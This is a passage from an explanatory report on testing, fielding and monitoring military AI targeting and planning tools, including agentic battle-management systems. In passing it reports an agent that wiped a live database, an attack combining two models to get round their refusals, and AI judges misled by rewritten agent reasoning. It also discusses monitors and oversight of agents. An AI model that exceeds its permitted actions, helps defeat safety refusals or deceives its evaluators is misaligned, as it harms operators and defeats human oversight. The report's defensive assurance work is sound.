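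Officers drew different conclusions from the same experiment. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* contrasts Major General Robert Claude's measured account with a press release from a few days earlier. Claude expected to need a human in the loop for the foreseeable future. In the release, a colonel said the experiment had "proved human-machine teaming is no longer theoretical".

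The third experiment took place in Las Vegas in September 2025. Six industry teams and one Air Force team worked with American, Canadian and British operators, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) reports that the best of several AI tools planned faster than military professionals and made fewer errors. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the work, said the machines were up to 90 per cent faster and 97 per cent of the best tools' plans were viable.

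These results are good evidence that planning software can now match or beat trained staff on some problems. However, the 97 per cent figure probably overstates the success rate a buyer would get, because picking the best tool after seeing the scores favours lucky ones. If five tools each had a true success rate of 90 per cent and each produced 30 plans, there would be a 64 per cent chance that at least one would score 97 per cent or better. A sensible next step would be to test the winner again on fresh problems. The site was also unclassified, so the experiment is weaker evidence about how the software would cope with an enemy's deception.

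### Realistic operation against an adversary

In an operational test, the brigade uses the tool in an exercise with bad weather, failing radio links and an opposing force that tries to make it fail. The opposing force might park rocket launchers among buses, hang nets over lorries or put out decoys. The brigade might then find that decoys fill the analysts' queue so quickly that real targets wait for hours. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets the US Department of Defense's procedures for such tests of AI-enabled systems.

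Testers can also search for failures, using each result to choose the next test. If the tool flags a bus with a long shadow, they vary the shadow's length and angle until they know which shadows cause the error. The Department of Defense recommends this search because a fixed test plan can miss failures that lie between its test points. However, the search does not measure how often the failures will occur in war. Enemies may also attack the software by corrupting its training data or by querying it to extract sensitive information. *War Department Issues Cyber Developmental Test & Evaluation Manual* (Jamison, 2026) reports new American guidance on testing for cyber threats.

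Exercises are short, so they produce few examples. If 40 military vehicles pass under the drones and the tool finds 38, it has achieved the promised detection rate of 95 per cent, but its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 83 to 99 per cent. The opposing force in an exercise also has less time to study the tool's mistakes, perhaps two weeks, than a real enemy, who will have months.

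### How many trials a claim needs

Armed forces have long rated new technology on a nine-point readiness scale, on which a working prototype in an operational environment scores seven. Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, point out that an AI model can reach that level and still fail on inputs unlike its training data. Even when conditions stay the same, a successful demonstration is weak evidence, because a system that fails in one trial in ten has a 35 per cent chance of passing ten trials in a row.

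Suppose the army wants to show with 95 per cent confidence that the tool flags fewer than one civilian bus in 100. If the true rate were exactly 1 per cent, the chance of testing *n* buses without a flag would be 0.99 to the power *n*. The army needs that chance to be no more than 5 per cent. It is just over 5 per cent with 298 buses and 4.95 per cent with 299, so the army needs to test 299 buses without a flag. If the tool flags one bus, the total rises to 473 with no further flags.

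The calculation assumes that the trials are independent. A drone video with 299 frames of the same bus is closer to one trial than to 299, because whatever causes an error in one frame will probably cause one in the next.

The 299 trials also cover only one set of conditions. Five kinds of terrain, four kinds of weather and three cameras make 60 combinations, and testing each to the same standard takes 17,940 trials. A tool that flagged only one bus in 1,000, ten times better than the claim requires, would have a 74 per cent chance of completing the trials for any one combination without an error, but almost no chance of doing so for all 60. To avoid rejecting good tools, the army would have to allow some failures and run still more trials.

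### What testers do instead

A test team can reduce the work by testing a sample of the combinations. It can cover every pairing of terrain with weather, terrain with camera and weather with camera by testing 20 of the 60. That takes 5,980 trials, a third of the full number. The team then infers how the tool will behave in the other 40 combinations, and can be wrong. For example, the tool might cope with any two of snow, towns and the third camera, but fail when all three coincide. The Department of Defense warns that such designs tend to make machine-learning systems look more predictable than they are and to miss their worst behaviour.

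Simulation makes each trial very cheap and allows tests too dangerous to run live. The team can render thousands of buses in any weather. But it must first show that the model responds to rendered images as it does to real ones, which is difficult because models can respond to features that people don't notice. Live data for this comparison usually cover only a small part of what the team wants to simulate, and building a faithful simulation can itself be a long and expensive project.

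Mathematical proof could in principle replace sampling for some properties. The department cites a tool that verified safety properties of a network with 10,000 neurons. Networks of that size are useful for some safety-critical jobs but are orders of magnitude smaller than a large language model.

The army can also reduce testing by approving the tool for fewer conditions. If it approves the tool only for open farmland in daylight, with two cameras and three kinds of light, there are six conditions and 1,794 trials. The brigade would then not be approved to use the tool at night, in towns or in snow, perhaps when it most wants help, and commanders may be tempted to use it there anyway. Software can help enforce the limits through runtime assurance, in which a monitor checks whether the model can handle the current input and, if not, switches to a more dependable alternative. For the vehicle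 tool, the monitor could turn off flagging at dusk and hand the search back to the analysts. The army would then have to test the monitor too, and check that the analysts were ready to take over.

For a tool that nominates targets, narrow limits are usually the best choice because the army can see their drawbacks and widen them as it gathers evidence. Errors hidden by a sampling design or a poor simulation may be discovered only after an attack.

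### An assurance case for the tool

The person who decides whether to field the tool needs more than test reports. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) proposes organising the evidence around explicit claims. Its seven authors come from the Pentagon's AI office and two research organisations that work for it. Under the framework, a project team first writes down its claims and how it will test them. The team then collects evidence and improves the system until the responsible people accept that the evidence supports the claims. After fielding, it keeps the claims and evidence up to date.

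Kapusta and colleagues have every case support the same top-level claim, that a system used within its declared limits will do its job "without introducing unacceptable risks" at any point in its life. The project breaks this claim into narrower ones, such as the one about buses.

| Part of the case | Content for the vehicle tool |
|---|---|
| Claim | Over open farmland in daylight, with either approved camera, version 4 flags fewer than one bus in 100 |
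| Evidence | No flags on 299 different buses in each of six conditions, with every image sent through the brigade's radio link; records showing that none of these buses appeared in the training data |
| Argument | If the true rate in a condition were 1 per cent or more, a clean result there would have had less than a 5 per cent chance; the buses, cameras and link match those the brigade will encounter or use |
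| Remaining doubt | Damaged or unusual buses, deliberate disguise, and the chance that a clean result was luck |

A reviewer can now challenge specific parts of the case. If many of the 299 buses belonged to one company and had the same white roof, the trials were less independent than they looked. The claim also leaves out tractors and lorries, which presumably account for many of the 198 wrong flags. The project needs further claims about those vehicles, missed targets and the analysts.

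Whether a precision of 32 per cent is acceptable also depends on the intended use. It might be enough for a tool that analysts use to decide where to look first, but no honest case could support an attack based on a flag alone with that precision. The case would therefore include the lawyer's earlier condition requiring a second image before any attack.

The framework's main weakness is that Kapusta and colleagues let each organisation decide how much risk is acceptable and who accepts the case. A project could argue well for a claim that is too weak to matter. They also acknowledge that programmes will need more detail before they can apply the process. Even so, recording the remaining doubt makes it harder for an approving official to deny later having been told about it.

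### The decision to field

Testers supply the evidence, but someone with authority over the operation and its risks has to decide whether to field the system. Britain assigns that decision according to the level of ethical risk, and the United States according to how the system is being bought. The Department of Defense describes the pre-fielding review under Directive 3000.09 as mandatory for all AI-enabled systems, but the directive itself covers weapons, so a project office could argue that a stand-alone tool doesn't need the review. A senior officer outside both the project office and the brigade that wants to use the vehicle tool should decide whether to field it.

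That officer can approve the tool with restrictions. The department recommends fielding AI in phases, with limited functions or selected users at first. An initial approval might allow one brigade to use only version 4, with two named cameras, over open farmland in daylight. It might also limit each analyst to 100 flags per shift, require a second image before any attack, and expire after 60 days unless the officer renews it. With that limit, the 293 flags in the example would need three analyst shifts, and a brigade that could not staff them would have to search a smaller area.

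Schedules make this decision harder because conventional project plans include each task only once. Developers of machine-learning systems often train several models before one is satisfactory, and they can't know in advance how many they will need. Suppose the army allows 12 weeks for testing, and two unplanned rounds of retraining take up eight of them. If the fielding date stays fixed, the remaining four weeks are enough to repeat the quick tests of the model, but probably not to assemble analysts, troops and an opposing force. The officer would then have plenty of evidence about how the model handles images, but very little about how people use the system or how an enemy might respond to it.

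Some software bypasses the normal process. The National Academies found in 2023 that the Air Force had no standard, repeatable way to test and integrate AI, and that Project Maven's functions had been added to a major intelligence system already in service.

War increases the pressure to field tools quickly. During the 2026 war with Iran, technical experts prototyped dozens of apps alongside operators at US Transportation Command, which moves troops and supplies (Vincent, 2026, *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators*). The head of Air Force special operations said an AI tool had "saved a lot of aircraft" in the same war (Seck, 2026, *AI tool has ‘saved a lot of aircraft’ in Epic Fury*). Working beside users gives developers the early feedback that testers recommend, and a commander who sees aircraft saved has a good reason to keep the tool. But success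 in use doesn't provide an error rate, because users may never find out about the wrong outputs they acted on.

Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's joint AI centre, has warned against fielding AI as fast as possible to keep up with China. At the launch of a CNAS report, he said troops would then discover on the battlefield that systems didn't work as intended, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. He also doubted that every wartime update could go back to a central test facility, and suggested training qualified testers to work inside units. That would save time, but these testers might serve under the commander who wants the update. They would need to report to someone else, particularly now that the Pentagon's independent test office has lost about half its staff.

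How strictly a system is tested should depend on what it does. Wallin worries that the Pentagon will cause delays if it tests personnel software the same way it tests weapons. Browne and Bailey accept that thousands of test cases take time and money but think they are justified where failure could be disastrous in combat. If a commander decides that the vehicle tool is needed before testing is finished, the approval should list the remaining tests and set a date for each. Until the trial with analysts is complete, the brigade could use the tool's flags to decide where to send its drones, but not to nominate targets.

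## Testing systems that plan and act in many steps

Testers can count the vehicle-flagging tool's right and wrong answers image by image. An agentic system is harder to score because it uses each result to choose its next step. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* (2026) argues that agents built on language models suit data fusion and battle management better than older software does, because they can turn a commander's intent into a list of tasks and keep collecting information until they reach the goal. This ability also shifts initiative and some of the interpretation from the staff to the software.

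### Agent Network

On 25 June 2026 the US Department of War launched Agent Network, a project from Hegseth's January memorandum. According to the department's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the network's agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options "within seconds". The department's AI office leads the project with the American commands for the Pacific, Europe and Latin America. The contractors include Palantir, which supplies Maven, and a newer company, Lumbra.

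The department says that Agent Network does not autonomously select or strike targets and that commanders remain in charge of every decision, which makes it a decision-support system. The department also promises "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" throughout development and fielding, along with "aggressive timelines", but its announcement doesn't describe the tests or set a pass mark.

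Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026) quotes a defence intelligence official from outside the programme who was enthusiastic about letting people across the department build their own agents. The official also said tracking how every agent performs is a major challenge and governing all of them will be nearly impossible. Illia Pashkov, who runs an AI company, told the outlet he had watched agents do weeks of analysts' work in an afternoon. He also mentioned a company whose agent had wiped a live database.

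### What ordinary tests take for granted

Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, ask how much confidence a promise like the department's can justify. They screened 26 documents on testing AI, mostly American, British and NATO texts, extracted 240 distinct test practices, and worked out what each practice assumes about the system being tested. They ran no experiments, but used about a dozen interviews with experts in testing, procurement, AI evaluation and military policy to help interpret the results.

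They found eight assumptions, in four groups, and argue that agents weaken all of them.

| Group | What testers assume | What an agent changes |
|---|---|---|
| The system can be specified | Possible behaviour falls into classes, and a sample can represent each class | The agent puts together new actions as it goes |
| | Testers know the inputs when they design the test | The agent chooses its sources while running |
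| | The set of connected tools and databases is fixed | The set can grow after approval |
| It stays stable | Repeated trials are independent draws from one stable process | Each step feeds the next, and memory can link one run to another |
| | Evidence stays valid until someone declares a change | Stored information alters behaviour without a new version |
| | The objective stays the same | The agent reorders its priorities as events unfold |
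| It can be judged from its parts | A component behaves in the whole system as it did alone | Agents pass each other free text that no designer specified |
| It can be supervised | A person has the understanding, authority and time to step in | Fast, shifting and delegated work strains all three |

The assumption that one test can cover a whole class of behaviour can fail. For example, an agent that allocates forces might propose sending a maintenance unit to a different support area and, separately, removing the unit protecting the main attack an hour before the attack begins. Both moves reassign a single unit, so a tester might put them in the same class, test only the harmless one and pass the whole class.

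Richard and colleagues say the problem lies in the assurance case's argument, which links test evidence to a claim about the system in service. An agent could pass every required test, and the results could be recorded honestly, but they might still poorly predict what it does in the field.

### A map that remembers and a plan that doesn't fit together

In one of the paper's five scenarios, an agent keeps a shared map of ships for a naval task group. It combines data from radar, aircraft, submarine sonar and allied reports, and requests more from particular platforms where it finds gaps. It carries the map over from one watch to the next, along with its own inferences, which it doesn't separate from what the sensors observed.

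Suppose at 02:00 the radar picks up a slow contact near a fishing ground, and the agent records it as a fishing boat. The watch changes at 04:00. The new officer sees "fishing boat" on the map and cannot tell that nobody has looked at the contact. At 05:00 one patrol aircraft is free and could usefully search either of two places. Because the contact already has a label, the agent sends the aircraft to the other place. The testers ran the same software with an empty memory, and in that state it would have sent the aircraft to the contact. If the boat is laying mines, it has gained several hours to do so.

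Nobody has changed the model, the code or the settings, so a rule that requires re-testing only for new versions does not apply. The navy could return the system to its tested condition by wiping its memory at every change of watch, but it bought the system largely to maintain a continuous picture from one watch to the next.

The agent's freedom to choose sources also makes test results harder to interpret. If the agent relies more on sonar in fog, and the map is worse in fog, testers can't easily tell whether the fog or the change of sources made it worse.

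In another scenario, an agent called an orchestrator divides a campaign plan among three subagents, which handle supply, strikes and intelligence collection, and then merges their answers. The strike subagent proposes an attack at 06:00 with eight aircraft from a northern airfield. The supply and collection subagents have both assumed a noon attack, so the fuel convoy arrives at 09:00 and a drone goes to confirm the target at 10:00. Each sub-plan is sound on its own assumptions and would pass a separate test, but together they require aircraft without fuel to attack an unconfirmed target.

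Staff officers comparing their drafts might have noticed the clash, but Richard and colleagues point out that the orchestrator takes over those exchanges, which removes the checking that happened in them. The planner can also give two headquarters different plans from identical inputs, even when neither headquarters has made a mistake, so one good plan is weak evidence that the planner is reliable.

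### Narrower claims about what an agent may do

Richard and colleagues conclude that the documented methods cannot support broad claims such as "this planner is safe for command and control". They propose ten narrower claims that testers might be able to support if the methods mature. None of the ten is about supervision, because judging it would require human-factors research and a measured baseline of the system's behaviour.

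The most familiar claim is that an agent can be trusted in one defined role and setting, such as advising on supply routes in a named region. Developers of automated cars already work this way, listing the roads, speeds and weather a car should handle and drawing test scenarios from that list. Battlefield conditions are harder to list in advance, and an enemy will look for those the list leaves out.

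Testers would also need to recognise when an agent has followed a bad plan to an answer that looks acceptable. An agent might recommend the right bridge after consulting the wrong map, and the same mistake could lead to a wrong recommendation next time. Several new benchmarks therefore score each step, including the choice of tool and the order of actions. Human reviewers are expensive, so developers increasingly use another language model to judge the record of the agent's steps.

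These AI judges have serious weaknesses. Richard and colleagues cite a benchmark, labelled by human experts, in which no judge performed well on every type of task. In other experiments, verdicts changed when researchers reworded the scoring instructions without changing their meaning. Rewriting an agent's stated reasoning while leaving its actions unchanged raised the rate of false positives by up to 90 per cent. An enemy who could influence what an agent writes might exploit this. Richard and colleagues would use such judges to explore failures and decide which records people should read first, but consider the judges poorly suited to certification.

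The remaining specification claim is that software checks high-consequence actions against explicit rules before they take effect. The check runs when the model's text is converted into a command to another program. A rule such as "send no strike request without an officer's approval" works well because a program can test whether the approval exists, while "respect the commander's intent" doesn't work well because nobody has a formal definition of it. Some designs guarantee only that the agent will obey a rule with at least a stated probability, which may not be enough for a strike request.

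### Claims about change over time

To tell whether an agent's behaviour has changed, testers need to know how much it normally varies. They can measure this by running the same task many times with the model, tools and starting memory held fixed. Suppose a planner chooses a northern route in 70 of 100 runs, and in 55 of 100 a month later. Chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 3 per cent of the time. With 20 runs each, the same proportions would be 14 and 11, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Repeated runs cost money, and a steady average can hide large swings on particular tasks.

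After finding a change, testers need to identify what caused it and decide whether it was a sensible response to events. Detailed logs show which memories and tools an agent used, but not which one caused the change. Testers can narrow down the cause by replaying a recorded run with one stored item altered. In the naval example, they would delete the "fishing boat" label and see whether the agent now sent the aircraft to the contact. This requires a record of where each memory came from, which developers rarely keep. Even if testers knew the cause, they would still have to decide whether the new priority served the commander's intent, and there is no agreed test for that.

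The army must then be able to correct the error everywhere it has spread, within the time the mission allows. By the time an officer relabels the boat, the false label may be in a summary, a message to an ally and a second agent's notes. Some researchers propose recording where information spreads so that a correction can follow it. Restoring an earlier copy of the memory is simpler, but it discards everything useful the agent has learned since. With either method, other agents may act on the old label before the correction arrives.

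### Claims about groups of agents

The other four claims concern agents that work together. One is that testers have become as confident in the whole group as they were in its members. To test the group, they can run the same scenarios with the agents connected in different ways, and attack the complete system as an enemy would. In an experiment that Richard and colleagues cite, two models each complied with less than 3 per cent of harmful requests when attacked alone, but an attacker who combined them succeeded 43 per cent of the time. The attacker chose the combination deliberately, so the figure isn't an estimate for a military planner, but it does show that combining safe models doesn't guarantee a safe system. The effects of coordinating agents are also difficult to measure. In seven of ten recent designs, the reported effect was smaller than the normal variation between runs.

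A second claim is that testers can observe and characterise the messages between agents. They can systematically distort these messages and see which distortions survive. Designers can also require a structured handover that records who delegated what to whom. A compulsory field for the time of attack would have exposed the campaign planner's clash between 06:00 and noon, but it would not expose an assumption that had no field.

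Testers could also support claims about how errors spread and where they started by planting known faults and tracking them. A published list of 14 ways in which groups of agents fail can guide which failures the tests cover. Agents that check work at each handover could stop some errors, but they would more readily catch a map reference with a missing digit than a well-formed reference to the wrong village.

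The last claim is that testers can detect abilities or goals that appear only in the group. One proposed method tracks 12 measures of behaviour, such as patterns of tool use and coordination, and treats it as a warning when they get worse. This claim is the least developed of the ten. Nobody has validated the thresholds, and a group could acquire a useful but unauthorised ability without any of the 12 measures getting worse.

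### Approval with an expiry date and an owner

Since some of this evidence can come only from use, Richard and colleagues describe the decision to field an agent as ongoing. If testers cannot resolve a doubt, the approval should state what conditions would end it and name someone responsible for the remaining risk. They borrow parts of the idea from aviation and nuclear power, which provide models for renewing approval when behaviour changes, and from American medical device regulators, who let manufacturers agree a limited range of modifications in advance.

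Suppose the brigade's supplier offers an agent that uses the vehicle-flagging tool. When told to find the launchers that shelled a depot, the agent reads reports, redirects drones, collects the tool's flags and keeps notes between shifts. The tool's approval expires after 60 days, but the agent's might end earlier if any of these conditions is met.

| The approval expires when | What this guards against |
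|---|---|
| 30 days have passed | Slow changes that no measurement has caught |
| The supplier changes the model or adds a tool or subagent | A combination that nobody has tested |
| The agent's choices differ from those of a frozen copy in more than 10 per cent of replayed missions | The effects of accumulated memory |
| The brigade gives the agent a new task or moves to new terrain | Use outside the operating limits |

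Richard and colleagues describe a way to test an agent against a frozen copy of itself. The army keeps the system exactly as approved, with its original memory, and periodically gives it a sample of the inputs that the fielded version received. A growing gap between the two versions' outputs shows that stored information has changed the agent's behaviour. The change may be useful, for example if the fielded version has learned where the enemy hides launchers, so the owner has to examine the disagreements and decide whether the change is good or bad.

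Richard and colleagues call the choice of thresholds a primary unresolved issue, so the 30 days and the 10 per cent here are guesses. If an expiry date falls in the middle of a battle, the owner should be able to grant a short extension with written reasons. The owner should not be the commander who wants to keep using the agent, because renewal would then probably become a formality.

### How strong the case is

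Richard and colleagues acknowledge the limits of their evidence. Classified programmes may already have methods that the public documents omit. Formal documents also miss much of the daily work of experienced testers and software teams, including continuous checks on new code. The paper therefore establishes a gap only in the public record, mainly in American, British and NATO sources. The researchers also found their interviewees through personal contacts. Many of the remedies come from preprints, and nobody has validated them in military command.

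The claim that agents strain test methods is an inference from how agents work. The inference is very strong for memory, because a trigger that responds only to declared changes will miss undeclared ones. How often this leads to a serious error is unknown. Groups of agents might conflict constantly, or a good orchestrator might catch nearly every conflict.

Like agents, officers remember, improvise, delegate and give different answers to the same problem, yet armies certify headquarters through exercises without listing every possible behaviour. This is a good argument against demanding exhaustive tests of agents. However, an army may run hundreds of copies of one model, and a shared flaw could mislead all of them at once. Richard and colleagues suggest buying from several suppliers partly for this reason. Commanders also have long experience of the mistakes that tired or overconfident officers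 make, but very little of the mistakes that agents make.

### How language models perform on planning tests

Researchers have begun to measure parts of the problem. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 language models on mission analysis, the stage at which a staff reads its orders and intelligence and defines the problem before proposing a solution. Planning experts wrote ten fictional crises, each with ten to twelve documents, and 1,257 pass-or-fail requirements for the models' briefs. Each model received the documents in a single prompt and could write up to 3,000 words. The best model, Muse Spark 1.3, met 62 per cent of the requirements.

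Models met 58 per cent of the requirements when one document stated the answer, 49 per cent when they had to combine facts and 33 per cent when they had to infer a judgement. In a crisis set in Cuba, one brief listed the regime's weaknesses and called for releasing evidence about killings, but it never explained how protecting civilians would weaken the regime, which was the point of the commander's approach. Models did best on the limits set by their orders (72 per cent) and worst at working out what the commander would need to know before deciding (31 per cent).

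Six in ten failures were omissions. These make real-time override harder, because an officer who could strike out a false sentence may not notice a missing one.

The study included no human-written briefs, which take a planning team a week or more to produce, so a real staff might score higher or lower than 62 per cent. The word limit also held some models back. An AI judge graded the briefs and agreed with the majority of four trained planners on 78 per cent of the verdicts used to check it. On the most serious kind of mistake, agreement fell to 64 per cent, where chance alone would have produced about 54. The finding about omissions is therefore more reliable than the count of about four harmful errors per brief.

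In a test covering ten crises, a content filter cut off some of the briefs that Claude Fable 5.1 wrote, in mid-sentence and without explanation. This happened to every brief for one crisis and to four of five for another. An army that had tested only the other eight crises would have discovered the problem during an operation.

In *WARBENCH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945, with names and places removed. Military lawyers annotated the legal limits in each scenario. Small models that can run on equipment near the front broke those limits in up to nearly 70 per cent of cases, while the leading closed models mostly complied. Performance also fell sharply when the researchers compressed the models to save memory or removed information from the scenarios. Asking models to reason explicitly before answering reduced the violations.

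The gap between large and small models matters in practice because a brigade with a poor radio link may have to run a compressed model on a vehicle, and tests of the full version in a data centre would not cover it. Some of the closed models' lead may come from memorised scenarios, however. Li and colleagues discarded scenarios that models seemed to have memorised from their training data, but their more rigorous check works only on open models.

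The U.S. Air Force's third DASH experiment is the only test here that compared tools with people. In that experiment, 97 per cent of the best tool's plans were viable. The Air Force reports that people took about 19 minutes to produce their plans, 48 per cent of which were viable. Colonel Ohlund gave Breaking Defense several reasons for caution: the organisers had deliberately put the staff under stress with unfamiliar problems, the winning company had reworked all the briefing data into a form its software could process, and none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use.

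Ohlund's team also counts generating courses of action as only one of 13 steps towards an executable plan. If software performed each step correctly 97 per cent of the time, and errors were independent and went uncaught, only 67 per cent of plans would be free of errors. Real errors would not be independent. An early error might cause errors in every later step, or a later step might expose it, and only a test of the whole chain can show which happens more often.

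*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) uses simulations in which language models act for nations over several turns, and counts how often they choose civilian targets. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues have released their documents and scoring rules, which also work for systems that plan in many steps, so a more direct test is now possible. An army could run the same ten crises several times on a newly approved agent and on a copy with a month of operational memory. The difference in their scores would be a first measurement of the instability that Richard and colleagues could only infer.

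## Monitoring, updating and retiring a fielded system

Once the brigade starts using the vehicle-flagging tool, the tool's test results gradually become a less reliable guide to its performance. The seasons change, the enemy learns to disguise its launchers, and the supplier sends new versions. The army has to notice such changes, decide which ones require a new test, and withdraw the tool when the evidence no longer supports using it.

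### Keeping a log

Under the contract terms suggested earlier, the army owns a record of each image, score and analyst's decision. After fielding, the record should also include the software version, the camera, the time the analyst took and any reason for rejecting the flag. If wrong flags increase, the project owner can check whether the increase began with a new software version or camera.

The AutoPractices Project recommends logging the targeting process, in more detail for riskier systems, and compares this to the "black boxes" in civilian aviation. The recorder need not be a physical device, since a network connection could send the entries to remote storage. The toolkit's participants also want to record events from the viewpoint of the people involved, as well as the system's reasoning, though for an image model a record of its reasoning could only be approximate.

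A log of flags leaves out every military vehicle that the tool missed. The army should therefore keep a random sample of the images in which the tool flagged nothing and have someone search them by eye.

### A drift alarm for the vehicle tool

The most direct way to detect drift is to compare the tool's answers with ground truth, meaning what each vehicle was, as established without the tool. For example, if patrols and later drone footage confirm that 500 vehicles a day were harmless, the project owner can count how many of them the tool wrongly flagged.

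In testing, the tool wrongly flagged 2 per cent of harmless vehicles, so the average count should be 500 × 0.02 = 10. The count varies by chance, with a standard deviation of √(500 × 0.02 × 0.98), or about 3.1. The owner sets the alarm at 20, slightly more than three standard deviations above the average. If nothing has changed, the alarm will sound on only about one day in 320. If the error rate doubles to 4 per cent, the average count becomes 20. The alarm will then sound on about half of days, with a 90 per cent chance of sounding at least once in three days.

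A lower setting would catch the change sooner. An alarm set at 15 would sound on nine days in ten if the error rate doubled, but also on about one normal day in 12, and the staff might learn to ignore it. Smaller changes are harder to detect. If the rate rises only to 3 per cent, the alarm at 20 sounds on about one day in eight. A weekly count detects slow drift better. The average week has 70 wrong flags, and an alarm at 95 would sound in about 85 per cent of weeks at the 3 per cent rate.

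These figures are valid only if the errors are independent. One foggy morning could cause dozens of related errors, and the daily count would then vary by more than 3.1 even if the tool had not changed. Before relying on the alarm, the owner should compare the calculated variation with the variation in several weeks of real counts.

### When ground truth is late or missing

Suppose confirmation takes ten days. If the error rate doubles on 1 March, the owner first sees that day's results on 11 March, and the alarm has only about an even chance of sounding then. By then the tool has raised about 100 extra wrong flags among the checked vehicles alone. In the earlier trial, analysts rejected about nine in ten wrong flags, so about ten of the extra ones would have reached the targeting cell. A more sensitive alarm would save a day or so at most, because most of the delay comes from confirmation.

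In war, often nobody learns whether a flag was correct. Nobody can safely inspect a wreck behind enemy lines, and the drones may lose track of a vehicle that drives away. The brigade can check mostly vehicles near its own positions, so it might still find a 2 per cent error rate there and miss an 8 per cent rate across the river. The analysts' rejections are a poor substitute for ground truth, because tired analysts reject fewer flags, which would make the tool appear to improve.

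Some warning signs don't depend on ground truth. In the earlier example, the tool raised 293 flags, of which 198 were wrong. If the wrong flags doubled, the total would rise to 491, and the owner would see the increase the same day. However, the arrival of about 200 more enemy vehicles would cause a similar increase, so the owner couldn't identify the cause from the total alone.

The army can also plant images whose contents it knows among the real ones. With 50 planted images of harmless vehicles a day, it would need ten days to collect the 500 that the alarm uses. The planted images may be out of date, and the software must remove them before any reach the targeting cell. If the brigade has a drone to spare, a better check is to send it back to a random sample of vehicles soon after the tool assesses them.

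If none of this is possible, the army should treat the missing evidence as a problem in itself. A brigade that has confirmed almost no vehicles for two weeks doesn't know whether the tool still performs as tested, and it should narrow the tool's use until it knows.

### Incidents and near misses

Suppose an analyst accepts a flag on a school bus, and the commander's second image shows children getting off. Nobody is hurt, but another brigade may be using the same version of the tool. Tradewind AI's checklist tells American project teams to enter near misses in a shared incident repository so that other projects can learn from them. The instruction itself doesn't define a near miss or set a deadline. For the vehicle tool, the army could require a report within 24 hours whenever an analyst accepts a flag that someone later finds to be wrong.

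Analysts will report fewer of their own mistakes if the reports go to the officer who writes their appraisals. The AutoPractices participants want an organisational culture in which users and developers exchange feedback honestly. An office outside the brigade could receive the analysts' reports and protect people who report honest errors. It should also accept claims from outside the army. After the 2019 raid in Syria, the wounded survivor and the families of the dead were best placed to say who had been in the vehicle.

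Incident reports help identify new kinds of failure but are a poor measure of how often failures happen. A brigade that reports ten near misses may simply be more candid than one that reports two.

### Changes that should force a new test

Lugo and Davis found that American acquisition guidance lacks such triggers, so a project office has to write its own. Triggers for the vehicle tool might look like this.

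| Change | Example | Why the old results may not hold | New test needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model version | The supplier retrains the tool on winter images | It may make new mistakes in any season | All declared conditions |
| New data | The drones get a different camera | The images differ from those in the tests | The model and the integrated system, using the new images |
| New theatre | The brigade moves from farmland to a port | Vehicles look different and fewer of them are military | Locally collected images and a new estimate of precision |
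| New user group | Reservists replace experienced analysts | They may reject fewer wrong flags | A trial with the new users |
| Connection to another system | Accepted flags go straight into a second program's target list | An error may spread before anyone notices it | The whole chain, including how to recall a flag |

The army can run a new version on stored images overnight, so it has little excuse for skipping that test. Testing the system for a new theatre is much harder, because someone must first collect and label images there.

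Tradewind AI's longer list of reasons to update a system's assessments includes new functions, drift, new risks, and changes in technology and the wider geopolitical context. Geopolitical change is too vague to oblige anyone to act. The toolkit also quotes a more precise rule from Directive 3000.09 on variants of approved autonomous weapons. A variant needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or "expected adversarial countermeasures" differ so much that the old approval no longer covers them. The army could borrow this list for the vehicle tool. The reference to countermeasures is particularly useful because an enemy that starts using inflatable decoys can invalidate the old tests even if the brigade changes nothing.

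Staff cuts and any new purpose for the system also belong on the list. Tradewind AI advises teams to watch for unplanned uses, such as a unit starting to use the flags to decide which roads to close.

Some systems change without an official update. The AutoPractices participants expect many systems to go through "tiny AI lifecycles" in the field, collecting data and retraining the underlying model. If a tool nominates targets, the army should test such changes before they take effect.

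Users may also need retraining after an update. If analysts have learned that flags scored above 0.9 are usually right, and the new version gives scores that high on weaker evidence, they will trust too many of its flags.

### Supplier updates

Updating a large language model means replacing it. According to undisputed evidence in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in the dispute over Claude described below, a supplier cannot patch a Claude model like conventional software and must train a new one instead. The Pentagon and the cloud providers tested each new version before approving it for operations. They gave it prompts that imitated real tasks and compared its behaviour with baselines and human responses. Anthropic neither ran nor supervised these tests, which is sensible because the supplier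 has an interest in the result.

Hegseth's target of having new commercial models in use within 30 days of release could mean repeating this work many times a year. An army can reduce the burden by skipping versions that offer little improvement. It can also give a new version to one brigade first and compare its error counts with those of brigades still using the old one. Tradewind AI asks teams to consider whether an update will cause risky downtime, which is another reason not to update every unit on the same day.

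### Systems shared within a coalition

Allies that share a tool also have to agree on what its labels mean. Courtney describes a similar problem within the American forces, where differences in labelling and data formats can stop one service from retraining or independently testing another's model until engineers convert the data. Approval may not transfer either. The Army's authorisation of software on its main network doesn't extend to equipment in the field, which needs a separate assessment.

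Allies would probably face the same difficulties, with more serious results. Suppose one army labels armoured ambulances as "military vehicles" and another labels them as "protected". A model retrained on both sets of images might start flagging ambulances, even though the law of armed conflict forbids attacking them.

If the first army discovers the fault and returns to the old version, its ally may still be running the new one and sending flags to a joint headquarters. Every shared flag should carry a version number so that the headquarters can filter out the suspect ones. The allies should also agree in advance to warn each other of faults within hours. A government can refuse to accept a tool's flags even though it cannot order another government to stop using the tool.

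### Rollback, suspension and withdrawal

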